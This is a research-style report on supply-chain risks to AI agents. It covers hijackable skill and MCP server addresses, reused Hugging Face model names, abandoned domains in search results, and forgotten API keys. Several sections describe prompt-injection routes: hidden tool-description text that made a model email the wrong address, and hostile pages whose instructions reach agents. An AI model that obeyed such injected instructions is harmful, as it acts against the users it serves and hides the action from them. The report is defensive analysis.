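GitHub measures popularity only once, in the week before the change. This suits projects that are already well known, but a developer may rename an account while a skill has only a dozen users, and thousands more may then install it through the old address without counting towards the threshold. This could explain how a skill with 2,032 downloads remained open to takeover. Another possible explanation is that its downloads were spread over many weeks, but the researchers don't give their dates.

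The problem may be more common with skills than with older kinds of software because skill marketplaces are new. Many projects were small a few months before the study, and their owners may have renamed their accounts before anyone outside knew about the projects.

Retirement covers only a project's full address, so someone else can still take the account name and publish different projects under it. A user who recognises a respected developer's account name therefore can't assume that the same person still holds it. Owners can also break their own redirects by giving a new project the old name of one they have renamed. GitHub warns against this because links to the old address will then lead to the new project.

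### Marketplaces that host their own copies

ClawHub is less exposed because it delivers skills from its own storage. If a publisher renames or deletes a GitHub account, a stranger who claims the old name can't alter ClawHub's copy just by creating a project on GitHub. At the time of the study, SkillsDirectory offered downloads from its website, but its command-line tool tried to fetch the same skills from GitHub, so a user's exposure could depend on which method they chose.

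Holzbauer and colleagues reported the weakness to the affected marketplaces and recommended that they distribute skills directly, as ClawHub does. They also suggested keeping fixed copies of each version, checking publishers more strictly and retiring old names. Package registries have used most of these measures for years.

A marketplace that stores its own copies of skills no longer depends on an old address, but it can still distribute malicious ones. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that in the ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub, one malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it. The marketplace also still has to decide whom to trust with updates. ClawHub relies on GitHub logins for its publishers, so someone who broke into a publisher's GitHub account might still be able to upload a new version.

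### Scanner warnings and false alarms

Marketplaces also scan skills for malicious behaviour. When Holzbauer and colleagues collected their data, the scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. If all these flags were correct, malicious skills would be far more common than abandoned accounts.

The researchers compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh and found good reason to doubt them, because they rarely agreed. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 6,032 of those were flagged by just one, and only 33 by all five. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Among the projects with the most installed skills, 61% contained at least one flagged skill.

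Scanners raise false alarms partly because they usually check a skill in isolation. A skill that reads passwords and connects to distant machines may seem dangerous by itself but be normal in a project for managing servers. The researchers therefore drew a random sample of 3,000 cases that had raised serious concerns in both Cisco's scanner and their own analysis with GPT-5.3. They could copy the surrounding GitHub project in 2,887 of these cases. A language model then compared each skill with the project's documentation and some of its code. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

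The model classified most of the serious warnings about skills in GitHub projects as having an innocent explanation. The sample excluded ClawHub skills because ClawHub stores them without a surrounding GitHub project, so the 0.52% figure can't replace ClawHub's 46.8%. ClawHub skills may also carry more risk, since 44% of them include scripts, compared with 12% to 16% of skills from the other sources.

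To keep costs down, the researchers gave the model no more than 200 lines of documentation and 100 lines from each of three other files, so it could have missed malicious code elsewhere in a project. They also counted a case as suspicious only if the project itself looked suspicious. A poor score on the combined measure of how well the skill fitted its project and how established the project was, which about 4% of cases received, was not enough. As a check, two researchers examined 20 randomly chosen projects by hand. Two of the projects had disappeared, and both researchers judged the other 18 harmless. A sample of 18 is too small to rule out a malicious share of several per cent.

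A scan is also poorly suited to finding abandoned accounts, because a skill may be harmless when scanned and become malicious only after a stranger takes over the account. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could make a whole project look benign, so comparing a skill with its project might not expose a careful takeover either. Finding an abandoned account requires a separate check on who controls it.

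Scanners miss hostile skills and also flag good ones. Constantin reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026) that the security company AIR got a harmless test skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents.

### What attackers have done so far

The known criminal campaigns have mostly used imitations. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described findings by the security company Zenity about attackers who copied existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though automated systems may have made many of them, as with the package registries.

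AIR found another campaign, in which an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved versions of popular coding skills since July 2026. The copies installed a Windows trojan, a malicious program disguised as something useful. On 26 November, AIR counted 487 public projects that still contained the malicious files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Of these, 413 were forks, copies of a project that GitHub users make in their own accounts. Another 20 were real developers' projects that the attacker had altered with a stolen access token. Skills.sh still listed one malicious skill and showed that it had passed three security audits.

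These campaigns suggest that attackers don't need to wait for a useful account name to become free, because anyone can publish a convincing copy immediately and marketplaces have done little to stop it. Abandoned accounts may become more attractive if marketplaces get better at removing imitations, because the old address already has a listing and a download history. Researchers closed the opening in the 121 skills before anyone is known to have used it.

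Holzbauer and colleagues also found 12 working credentials in published skills, and 349 skills contained placeholder domains that redirected visitors to scams, as Ahmed reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (2026).

### Tool servers with old addresses

Agents also get new tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting language models to other software. An MCP server is a local or remote program that offers an agent tools, for example to search a database or send an email. Registries of these servers have the same weakness as the skill marketplaces.

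Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries in the summer of 2025. Four of the registries, with 52,539 entries between them, only listed links, and more than 99% of those links led to GitHub. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links, including 212 for which GitHub no longer had an account with the listed name. Another 304 links still worked but redirected from an old account name that nobody held.

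In 139 of the redirected cases, the developer seemed to have resubmitted the server under the new account name. The registry then had two entries for the same server, and users had no obvious reason to avoid the older one.

The two groups together make up about 1% of the entries, ten times the rate that Holzbauer and colleagues found for skills. But the MCP study used a much looser test. It checked only whether an account with the old name existed, not whether GitHub had retired the project name. Some of the deleted accounts may also have still been within the 90 days in which nobody can claim the name, and the four registries may have listed some of the same servers. The number of servers that a stranger could have taken over was therefore probably lower than 516.

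Someone who takes over an MCP server can affect more than the tools on that server. The model reads the descriptions of all available tools together, so a hostile description can influence how it uses other tools. In Li and Gao's tests, text in the description of a tool unrelated to email caused the model to send an email to the wrong address, even though the agent never used that tool. Most of the programs they tested showed only a short confirmation that the email had gone out, so the user would not have noticed.

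The tests covered four programs (Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop) and three models from 2024 and 2025, with five runs for each combination. Newer models may resist such text better, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The update behavior is more relevant to abandoned accounts, because the programs fetched the latest tool descriptions when they restarted, without checking what had changed. Many users also start a server with a command that downloads its newest version each time. A new owner could therefore change an agent's instructions without the user reinstalling anything.

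The researchers reported their findings to the affected companies and registries but got no reply from mcp.so, the registry with the most links to accounts that no longer existed.

### Plugins that editors recommended before anyone had published them

AI code editors can recommend plugins, usually called extensions, and a developer who trusts the editor may install one without checking who published it. In January 2026, the security company Koi reported that several popular editors recommended extensions that didn't exist in the registry the editors used, so anyone could have registered the names.

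Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae are all based on Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and inherited its list of recommended extensions. Microsoft's licence doesn't allow other companies' products to use its extension marketplace, so these editors get their extensions from Open VSX, an alternative run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. Some of the names on the list that had a legitimate owner in Microsoft's marketplace were unclaimed in Open VSX.

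This resembles dependency confusion, because the same name can refer to different things in two registries. Here, however, the editor recommends an extension when the developer opens a certain kind of file or has certain software installed, so the developer doesn't need to have a misconfigured build or type a name. For example, the editor might recommend an extension for the PostgreSQL database to anyone who has PostgreSQL installed.

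Koi registered six of the names and uploaded extensions that did nothing. More than 1,000 developers installed them, according to Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*. The PostgreSQL extension had over 500 installations, although it had no icon and was described as a placeholder. A malicious extension could have read the developer's files, including source code and access keys.

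Koi attributes the installations to the editors' recommendations. That is the most likely explanation for extensions with no function, but an installation count can't prove it, because some developers may have searched for the names and automated systems may have downloaded the extensions for analysis. Koi also sells software that monitors extensions. Its headline figure of "millions of developers" is based on how many people use the editors, not how many saw a faulty recommendation.

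The finding is also less direct evidence about agents than the skill and MCP studies are, because a person saw the recommendation and chose to install the extension. The finding is relevant to agents mainly because these editors became popular as AI products, and because a hostile extension would run on a machine where an agent may have access to the developer's code and accounts.

Koi reported the problem to Google on 23 November 2025, and Google closed the report twice without planning a fix. Google accepted it on 26 November, after Koi explained that an attacker wouldn't need to break into anyone's account. A month later Google removed 13 extensions from the list, but Koi found that others remained. Google marked the problem as fixed on 1 January 2026. Cursor heard from Koi on 24 November and had fixed the problem by 1 December.

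Koi says that Windsurf never replied, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that Windsurf released a fix along with Cursor and Google. Both could be true if Windsurf fixed the list without telling Koi, though neither Koi nor The Hacker News reports this. Koi names Trae as one of the affected editors but doesn't mention any contact with its maker.

The Eclipse Foundation dealt with the problem in the registry. It worked with Koi to check the remaining names on the editors' lists, removed unofficial contributors from the accounts concerned, and added wider protections. These changes also covered editors whose makers hadn't responded and older versions that users hadn't updated. When an editor's maker corrects its recommendation list, only users who install the new version benefit.

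### Reused model names on Hugging Face

AI developers often download models from Hugging Face. A model's address there consists of the publisher's account name and the model's name, as with a project on GitHub. The download may include code as well as the model's weights, so someone who replaces a model may be able to run code on the machine that loads it.

Hugging Face let people reuse the names of deleted accounts. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) explained in *Model Namespace Reuse* how this could cause trouble in two situations. They work for Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud and AI security services.

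When a publisher deletes its account, its models disappear, and software that tries to download them fails. A stranger can then register the account name and upload a different model at the same address. The software downloads that model and starts working again, so its users may think the fault has been fixed.

In other cases, a publisher transfers its models to a new account, perhaps after another company buys it, and then deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old addresses, as GitHub does, until a stranger registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old model's name. Users then get the stranger's model. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* points out that the swap may attract less suspicion because users never experience an outage.

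#### Tests on Google and Microsoft services

Many companies choose models from a cloud provider's catalogue instead of downloading them from Hugging Face themselves. They may reasonably expect the provider to have checked these models. Saraf and Balassiano searched such catalogues for models whose original publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts.

The researchers found several of these models in the catalogue of Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI systems. Google still marked them as verified for use on Vertex AI. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded their own model under the old name, with code that would connect back to their servers. When Vertex AI ran the model, they gained access to its container, a restricted space separated from the rest of the system. They describe the container's reach within Google's cloud as limited.

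The researchers repeated the test with Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, and again gained access to the environment running the model. They had the same permissions as the model, which they describe as a first foothold in a customer's Azure account. An attacker's further access would depend on what the customer had allowed the model to reach. They removed the code from both models after the tests.

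The researchers' code ran on both services, which is strong evidence that the weakness was real, but the tests don't show that anyone had used it against a customer. The report mentions "several" such models in each catalogue without giving a number or saying how many customers used them. If nobody had deployed those models for a year, the practical danger was small.

Google had marked the model as verified on Vertex AI after checking that it would run on the service, but the mark remained after the publisher's account was gone. A customer could easily have thought that Google still vouched for whatever was at that address.

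#### What the companies changed

The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose publishers no longer exist. It marks them as "verification unsuccessful", and customers can't deploy them on Vertex AI. A daily scan should catch most deleted accounts, but if it only checks whether an account exists, it might miss one whose name a stranger registered before the next scan. The published description doesn't explain how Google handles that case.

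The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* likewise mentions Google's scans as the only change. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that they had discussed the issue with all three companies and that the risk remained.

Hugging Face had known about the weakness for almost two years by then. In October 2023, Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers "AI Jacking" Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023) carried a report by the company Legit Security, which had found dozens of renamed accounts whose old names were available. Legit Security recommended that Hugging Face retire old names, as GitHub does, and Hugging Face replied that it already did this for popular names.

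Hugging Face's protection for popular old names had failed in at least one important case. Legit Security's *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted* reports that the company was able to claim the former name of an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Hugging Face then added that name to its blocklist by hand. Unlike GitHub, it had apparently not told users what made a name popular enough to retire, so they couldn't tell which old names were safe.

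Hugging Face advised users to pin each model to an exact revision. If a stranger replaces the model, the software looks for a revision that the new project doesn't contain, and the download fails. This protects users even if they don't know the account has changed hands, but only if they pinned the original model before the takeover. They also don't receive improvements automatically.

Many developers evidently hadn't done so. Saraf and Balassiano searched public projects on GitHub and found thousands, including some well-known ones, that referred to models at addresses a stranger could claim. The references were in example code, documentation and default settings as well as in programs in use, so we can't tell from the count how many systems would have downloaded a replacement. Google's daily scan doesn't protect projects that fetch models directly from Hugging Face. The researchers also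 found vulnerable models on Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, and don't mention a similar check there.

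## Dead, placeholder and invented web addresses that agents still visit

Agents also open web pages that aren't on any trusted list. They may get the address from a search engine, from a document such as a skill, or from the model, which can reproduce an address from its training data or make one up. A high search ranking or a mention in a skill doesn't confirm who owns the domain today, even though it makes the page look like a reasonable source.

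### How an agent chooses a page

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an error in a program. The agent sends the error message to a search tool, which returns a ranked list of addresses with short descriptions. The agent picks a promising one, and a second tool downloads the page. *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* (Antipov, 2026) reports that, in Claude's case, a language model then summarises the page for the agent. Hostile instructions on the page can end up in the summary, where they look like ordinary advice. *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites* (Lagonsin, 2026) points out that the user may have little idea of what the agent read.

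Search results can work as an informal allowlist, because Claude's fetch tool opens only addresses that came from the user or a search. According to Willison (2026), this rule protects against a hostile page that tries to make the model leak private data in a web address, although a researcher found a flaw in it in July 2026. The rule doesn't protect against an abandoned domain that the search engine still lists.

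A skill can send an agent to a page more directly. According to Constantin, AIR's harmless test skill got past several scanners and referred agents to a documentation page outside the skill. A scanner that reads only the skill's files will find the page's address but not its contents, which whoever controls the page can change after the scan.

### Search results for domains that nobody owns

In October 2026, AIR published a study of abandoned domains in search results. Its researchers compiled about 2,000 queries that an AI assistant might make in an ordinary session and checked roughly 6,500 sites. They found 36 domains in the results that nobody owned and anyone could have bought. Some came up for everyday programming questions, such as one about a Python error.

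That is about one site in 180. The share of searches that would lead an agent to a dead domain could be higher or lower, because this figure counts every site equally. An agent is much less likely to open a site at the bottom of the results for an obscure query than one at the top for a common query.

Dead domains stay in search results because a search engine answers queries from an index, a stored record of pages its software visited earlier. Rankings depend partly on links from other sites, and those links remain when a domain expires. If a site stops responding, the search engine may keep trying it for a while before dropping it, since most outages are temporary. Generic domains normally spend at least five weeks offline before their release, so any among the 36 had probably stayed in the index for at least that long.

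An agent that tries to open an unregistered domain gets an error and can move on to the next result. The danger starts when somebody registers the domain and publishes hostile instructions there. According to AIR, this is easier for an attacker than building a new site and waiting for it to rise in the rankings. That may be right, but the new owner might not keep the old site's position for long, because the search engine will eventually revisit the page and may rank its new contents lower.

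AIR showed a possible route for an attack but no actual attacks. Antipov makes the same point and adds that the damage would depend on what the agent can do. An agent that only summarises what it finds might give a wrong answer, while one that can run commands might run an attacker's code on the developer's computer.

Attackers publish hostile pages for agents, and they don't need abandoned domains to do it. In the same study, AIR found sites with text addressed directly to AI agents, sites that showed agents different content from what people see in a browser, and a GitHub project whose introductory file contained malicious commands. The security company Zscaler had already found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

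AIR followed up with a larger test on 23 November. According to *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026), AIR sent 4,719 programming queries to eight search services that developers can connect to agents, including Brave, Perplexity and Tavily, and checked more than 282,000 results. Content already known to be malicious appeared in the results of 534 searches, or about 1.4% of searches if every query went to every service. The rates for individual services ranged from 0.8% to 2.2%.

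Faisal writes that AIR grouped its findings into six kinds of attack, one of which is re-registered domains. This suggests that AIR may have seen at least one such attack, which would go beyond the October study, but the article gives no count or example of them. In the only case it describes in detail, somebody built a page about a cryptocurrency project to rank first.

The November test has other limits. AIR wrote the queries itself, basing them on the 850 sessions with the most searching out of 8,684 sessions in which coding agents fixed real software faults. Agents that search less would encounter fewer bad results. AIR has not released its queries or its scanner, so other researchers can't check what it counted as malicious. The test also covered only what the search services returned, and a malicious result does no harm if the agent never opens it or ignores its instructions. Still,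 both AIR studies used the kinds of searches that agents make, so they concern agents more directly than most research on bad web addresses.

### Placeholder domains that became real websites

Writers of software documentation often need an example web address. IANA, the body that keeps the internet's central registers of names and numbers, reserves example.com, example.org and example.net for this purpose, so nobody can register them. But many writers want something more descriptive and choose a generic-sounding name that is an ordinary domain.

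In September 2026, the company Manifold Security found that several such domains were redirecting visitors to scams. About 359,000 files on GitHub cited the domains, as did the 349 agent skills that Ahmed mentions. Manifold observed the redirects on macOS. The sites used cloaking, showing the scams to some visitors and something else to others.

Manifold also reported on another placeholder domain, cited by more than 1,700 public GitHub projects, including some that contained agent skills or documentation for MCP servers. Ax Sharma, Manifold's head of research, said that anyone could have registered the domain and that someone had. According to The Hacker News (2026), it had been serving malicious content to Windows users since at least June.

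A Windows user who opened the site saw what looked like a routine security check. The page copied a command to the user's clipboard and showed instructions to paste it into a Windows dialog box and run it, which would download more code. Security researchers call this trick *ClickFix*. A Mac user saw only a message that the site required a Windows computer. Someone who checked the address from a Mac might therefore have thought the site was broken or badly designed, without suspecting that it distributed malware.

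The large counts measure how often the names appear in files, not how often anyone visits them, and GitHub holds many copies of the same files. Most readers understand that an example address should be replaced, and software tests often use one without connecting to it. The risk is greater when a developer copies an example and forgets to change the address, because a working program may then send requests to a domain a stranger controls.

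The Windows attack was aimed at people, since it relied on someone pasting a command into a dialog box. The Hacker News mentions prompt injection only as a possibility, and neither case includes a harmed agent. An agent that reads web pages through a simple download tool might not receive the malicious version, because the site showed different content depending on the visitor's system. An agent that controls a browser on a Windows computer could be in more danger. A page that tells visitors to run a command looks much like a prompt injection to such an agent, even if its author wrote it for people.

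Cloaking also makes these sites difficult to check in advance. Manifold warns that someone can scan a skill, look up the domain from their own machine and find nothing wrong, while a Windows user's agent would receive something different from the same link. By the time The Hacker News published its article, Google's Safe Browsing list and the scanning service VirusTotal had both marked the domain as malicious, so a browser or agent that checks such a list can now block it. That doesn't protect anyone from the next placeholder that a criminal registers. Reserved names avoid this risk because criminals can't register them.

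### Wrong login addresses from a chatbot

Models can invent web addresses, just as they invent package names. In 2025, researchers at the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family for the login pages of 50 brands. They asked in everyday language, for example by saying that they had lost their bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the answers contained 131 different hostnames (the parts of web addresses that identify sites) and that the brands did not control 34% of them.

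Netcraft's more detailed results show that the 34% is a share of domains. The 131 hostnames were on 97 domains. The right brands owned 64 of these, unrelated businesses owned five, and the other 28 were unregistered, parked or had no active content. Of those 28, a stranger could register only the unregistered ones, because a parked domain already has an owner. Netcraft doesn't say how many were unregistered.

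Netcraft's 34% is the share of suggested domains that the brands didn't own. Netcraft counted each domain once, no matter how often the model suggested it. If a model gave a bank's correct address nine times and a wrong one once, both would carry the same weight. The share of wrong answers could have been much smaller than 34%, so the figures don't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own.

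The models did worse with regional banks, credit unions and other smaller companies than with global brands. Netcraft attributes this, plausibly, to these companies appearing less often in training data. A test with only famous names would therefore underestimate the problem. But GPT-4.1 is now several generations old, and a newer assistant can search for a login page instead of relying on its training data, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to current products.

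AI tools that search the web can still give users a harmful address. Netcraft found that Perplexity, an AI search engine, once answered a question about the Wells Fargo bank's login page with a link to a phishing site, a fake page that collects passwords. The page was on Google Sites, where anyone can publish. Perplexity hadn't invented the address, and Google owned the domain, so a check for lapsed or unregistered domains would not have caught the problem.

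All these results concern people who ask a chatbot for a link and then open it. An agent might make the same mistake if a user told it to log in somewhere and it relied on the model's memory for the address, but Netcraft didn't test that.

### Invented domains that criminals later registered

Unit 42, which also tested reused model names on Hugging Face, published a much larger study, *Phantom Squatting*, on 30 June 2026. It covers 913 brands in fields such as finance, health care, logistics and government. The researchers used software to write 685,339 prompts about the brands' websites and services, and gave them to two small, inexpensive models released in April and June 2025. They ran each prompt at three levels of randomness because models tend to produce more unusual addresses when they choose less likely words.

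The models produced 2.1 million unique web addresses, of which 809,455 (about 37%) were dead. Another 13,229 (0.6%) were already listed as malicious in security databases, mostly for spreading malware. The share of dead addresses was 44.6% for one model and 27.5% for the other. Across both models, it was 43% at the highest level of randomness and still almost 35% at the lowest.

These rates are probably much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers deliberately exploited known weaknesses of language models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise. For instance, a prompt might ask for the address of a postal marketplace's administrative dashboard, which may have no public address. A model that gives one anyway is probably guessing.

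Unit 42 says that the dead addresses came from about 250,000 domains that anyone could register, but this is hard to reconcile with its other results. By its own breakdown, about half of the dead addresses had an invented path on a registered domain, and 39.5% had an invented subdomain of an existing one. A stranger can't normally register either of these, because the domain already has an owner. Only 10.8% of the dead addresses, or about 87,600, used an unregistered domain. Even if each used a different one, that would be fewer than 90,000 domains, and Unit 42 doesn't explain the difference.

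The researchers put the unregistered domains on a watchlist to see whether anyone would register them. Unit 42 describes in detail two criminal cases that followed, both involving imitations of national postal services.

In the first case, on 8 March 2026, the two models between them produced 13 addresses at a domain that resembled that of a postal service's online marketplace. The domain appeared at every randomness setting. Somebody registered it 23 days later and set up a fake version of the marketplace. The site collected card details and identity documents, and a control panel let the criminals handle victims' one-time passwords by hand. Files left on the server showed that they had used an AI coding assistant to build the site.

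The second case began on 18 February, when the models produced addresses at a domain that looked like it belonged to another postal service's app. On 10 April, 51 days later, somebody registered the domain and put up a close copy of the postal service's website. The copy offered a malicious Android app, with an invented 4.8-star rating and a claim of more than two million users.

In such cases, Unit 42's evidence shows that models produced certain domain names before criminals registered them. Unit 42 infers that criminals are registering invented domains to catch traffic from AI systems, but the order of events isn't enough to show that. The criminals in the first case used AI to write their software, but nothing in the account shows that they got the domain name from a model. A brand name followed by a word such as "app" or "login" is an obvious choice for imitating a company. With so many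 names on the watchlist, criminals would probably have chosen a few of them anyway.

One of Unit 42's four shorter examples supports this explanation. Criminals registered a domain imitating a United Arab Emirates bank 11 months before the researchers' models produced the same name. Unit 42 sees this as proof that the models' inventions are predictable, but it could equally mean that people and models produce the same plausible names. The study also doesn't report how many domains on the watchlist were registered for any purpose, including harmless ones, so readers can't compare the criminal cases with what chance would produce.

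Unit 42 also detected re-registrations of the UAE domain and of a domain that imitated a European bank, so at least these two names had earlier owners. An address that a model seems to have invented may once have existed, and the model may have learned it from old web pages.

According to Unit 42, a domain that nobody has owned before gives attackers an advantage because blocklists contain nothing about it on the day a criminal starts using it. A lapsed domain may be even more useful to them, since a reputation system might still rate it as safe.

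The victims in both postal cases were people, and Unit 42 doesn't show that a chatbot's answer led any of them to the fake sites. They may have followed links in text messages or advertisements, as phishing victims usually do. The study therefore offers good evidence that the names attracted criminals, but very little evidence of how much traffic AI systems sent to those names.

Unit 42 regards autonomous agents as the most serious potential target. A person who reaches a fake site still has to enter a password or install something, and may become suspicious first. An agent that downloads documentation or code from an address its model produced could act on it immediately. The argument is reasonable, but the study includes no agent that did this. The risk also depends on the agent's tools. Claude's fetch tool should refuse an address that came only from the model's memory, while a coding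 agent with command-line access may be able to request any address.

In the closest known case involving AI coding tools, an attacker advertised a domain instead of waiting for a model to invent it. Netcraft found a fake service for the Solana cryptocurrency network that sent developers' transactions to the attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub projects, apparently hoping that coding assistants would pick it up. At least five developers copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Some of these projects showed signs of AI tools such as Cursor, but that doesn't establish whether a tool suggested the code or the developers found it themselves.

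## API keys and accounts that outlive their purpose

An *API key* is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service, which uses it to identify the customer for access or billing. An agent usually needs one for its language model and others for tools such as a search engine or a database.

Unlike a domain, a key has no annual fee, and many keys have no expiry date, so a key typically works until somebody revokes it, even if the developer who created it has left, the project has ended or the company has closed. Nobody can re-register a key, but anyone with a copy can use it. The same key can also become more powerful if the service that accepts it adds new functions. A key doesn't cause an outage when it is abandoned or gains functions, so an unexpected bill may be the first sign of trouble.

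Online accounts can stay open for years after anyone last needed them, and access to them may depend on an email domain that has lapsed.

### Google keys that gained access to Gemini

For more than a decade, Google told developers that the API keys for services such as Maps were not secret. A website that shows a Google map includes its key in the page's code, where any visitor can read it. Google uses the key to identify which customer's project to bill, and developers can restrict the key to certain sites and services.

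Google's AI models made some of these keys sensitive. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that turning on the Gemini service in a project also let the project's existing unrestricted keys, including any already published on websites, access Gemini. Google didn't warn the owners. New keys were unrestricted by default, so a developer who had followed Google's instructions for adding a map could be exposed years later when a colleague turned on Gemini in the same project.

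Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes software that searches for exposed keys. The company scanned Common Crawl's November 2025 archive of web pages and found 2,863 working keys with access to Gemini. Their owners included financial institutions, security companies, recruitment firms and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed.

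A stranger with such a key could use Gemini at the owner's expense or read files the owner had uploaded to it. Truffle Security doesn't report how many of the projects contained private files, so the number at risk of a data leak may be much smaller than 2,863. But an archive of web pages doesn't cover keys in mobile apps.

Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, and Google replied four days later that the behaviour was intended. Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites. It then began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini, but had not finished the underlying fix when the findings became public. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* (2026) dates the disclosure to 26 February 2026.

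Google fixed this in stages. On 7 May, Gemini began refusing unrestricted keys that nobody had used for "an extended period", according to Google's documentation, which doesn't define the period. On 19 June, Gemini stopped accepting any unrestricted key, as Google (2026) announced to developers. Google also introduced "auth keys", which work only with Gemini by default and identify a particular program, and planned to refuse all older keys from September. Truffle Security accepts in *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) that these changes solve the central problem, because a key made for Maps can no longer turn into a Gemini key. But Google's description of auth keys mentions no expiry date, so a forgotten one could presumably keep working for years.

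Before the June deadline, Google emailed customers whose projects contained unrestricted keys. In the forum thread *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, one recipient reports checking every project in the organisation without finding the unrestricted key. Either Google's warning was mistaken or the organisation had lost track of a key.

Truffle Security also relays developers' own reports of large bills, including one for $10,000, one for $82,000 within 48 hours and one for $1 million. The $82,000 bill followed the theft of what the company calls a Gemini key, which may never have been a Maps key. The reports show how expensive a stolen key can be, but they aren't good evidence of how often criminals exploited this flaw.

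### Leaked keys that still work years later

The best figures on how long exposed keys survive come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing *secrets* (keys, passwords and other login data). It found 28.65 million new secrets in the changes that developers published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before.

Each year, GitGuardian also retests a group of secrets that it confirmed were working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% in January 2026. At that rate, half of the remaining secrets would still work in about eight years.

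The retest included only secrets leaked in 2022 that had originally worked, so one of the report's headings is wrong to describe the 64% as a share of all secrets leaked that year. GitGuardian doesn't give the number of secrets retested or a breakdown by service. It estimates that about 10% of working secrets can do little harm, for example because they open only a test system. The 64% also combines abandoned keys with keys that a company still uses every day and has never replaced.

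The second kind may be common, since replacing a key can break whatever depends on it. Developers copy keys into build systems, settings files and packaged programs, and a company that replaces a key but misses one copy may cause an outage. GitGuardian measured this copying after Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in November 2025 in which malicious npm packages collected secrets from developers' computers and build servers. Data from 6,943 of these machines contained 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

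Taking down a public copy of a key doesn't disable the key. GitGuardian found thousands of private code servers and program stores that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. Some of the program stores went offline within weeks, but in several cases the keys GitGuardian had found in them still worked.

Keys for AI services are a small but fast-growing part of the total. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 of them in 2025, an increase of 81%. Public changes on GitHub grew by 43%, which explains some of the rise. Better detection probably explains some too, because GitGuardian added 105 detectors that year, many for AI services, and can now identify keys it would previously have counted as generic. New providers are a particular problem because GitHub blocks many well-known types of key before developers can publish them but takes time to add new ones. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys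 for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

The retested group dates from 2022, before many of these AI services existed, so it can't show whether developers replace AI keys sooner than other keys.

### Keys in agents' settings and skills

Connecting an agent to more tools usually means creating more keys. A developer who wants an agent to search the web, read a database and update a design file might add an MCP server for each job, and each server needs a key to the service it uses. Developers commonly put all these keys in the agent's configuration file. If the developer later publishes the project with that file in it, strangers can copy the keys. When the developer stops using a tool and deletes its entry from the file, the key still works until someone revokes it at the service.

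GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them. They included database logins and keys for search services and the design tool Figma. GitGuardian searched published files, not running servers, although the report's summary attributes the leaks to MCP servers. Some of the other secrets may also have worked, because GitGuardian can't test many kinds of secret.

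GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, which often include instructions to write keys directly into the configuration file. Private projects may contain many more such keys. GitGuardian found some kind of secret in 32.2% of the internal code projects it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It gives no separate figure for MCP files in private projects.

Some services run MCP servers for their users, which puts many customers' keys in one place. GitGuardian found a flaw in one of these services, Smithery.ai, that exposed an access token with far too many permissions. The token gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers and access to the keys of thousands of customers. GitGuardian reports no criminal use of the flaw.

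Coding agents may also publish secrets in the code they help write. In 2025, 3.2% of public code changes that listed Claude Code as a co-author contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. But for much of the year, Claude Code's changes were about twice as long as others, so the rate per line may have been similar. By December, both the length and the leak rate of its changes had fallen to about the same level as those written by humans.

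Published skills contain few working keys. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 in their collection of 238,180 skills, or about one in 20,000, although their breakdown by service adds up to 14. Most were for AI services, including NVIDIA, the voice generator ElevenLabs and Google's Gemini, and a stranger could have used them at the owner's expense. The researchers suggest that the number is low because most skills are on GitHub, where developers know that anyone can read the code, whereas the contents of mobile apps and storage buckets seem less public.

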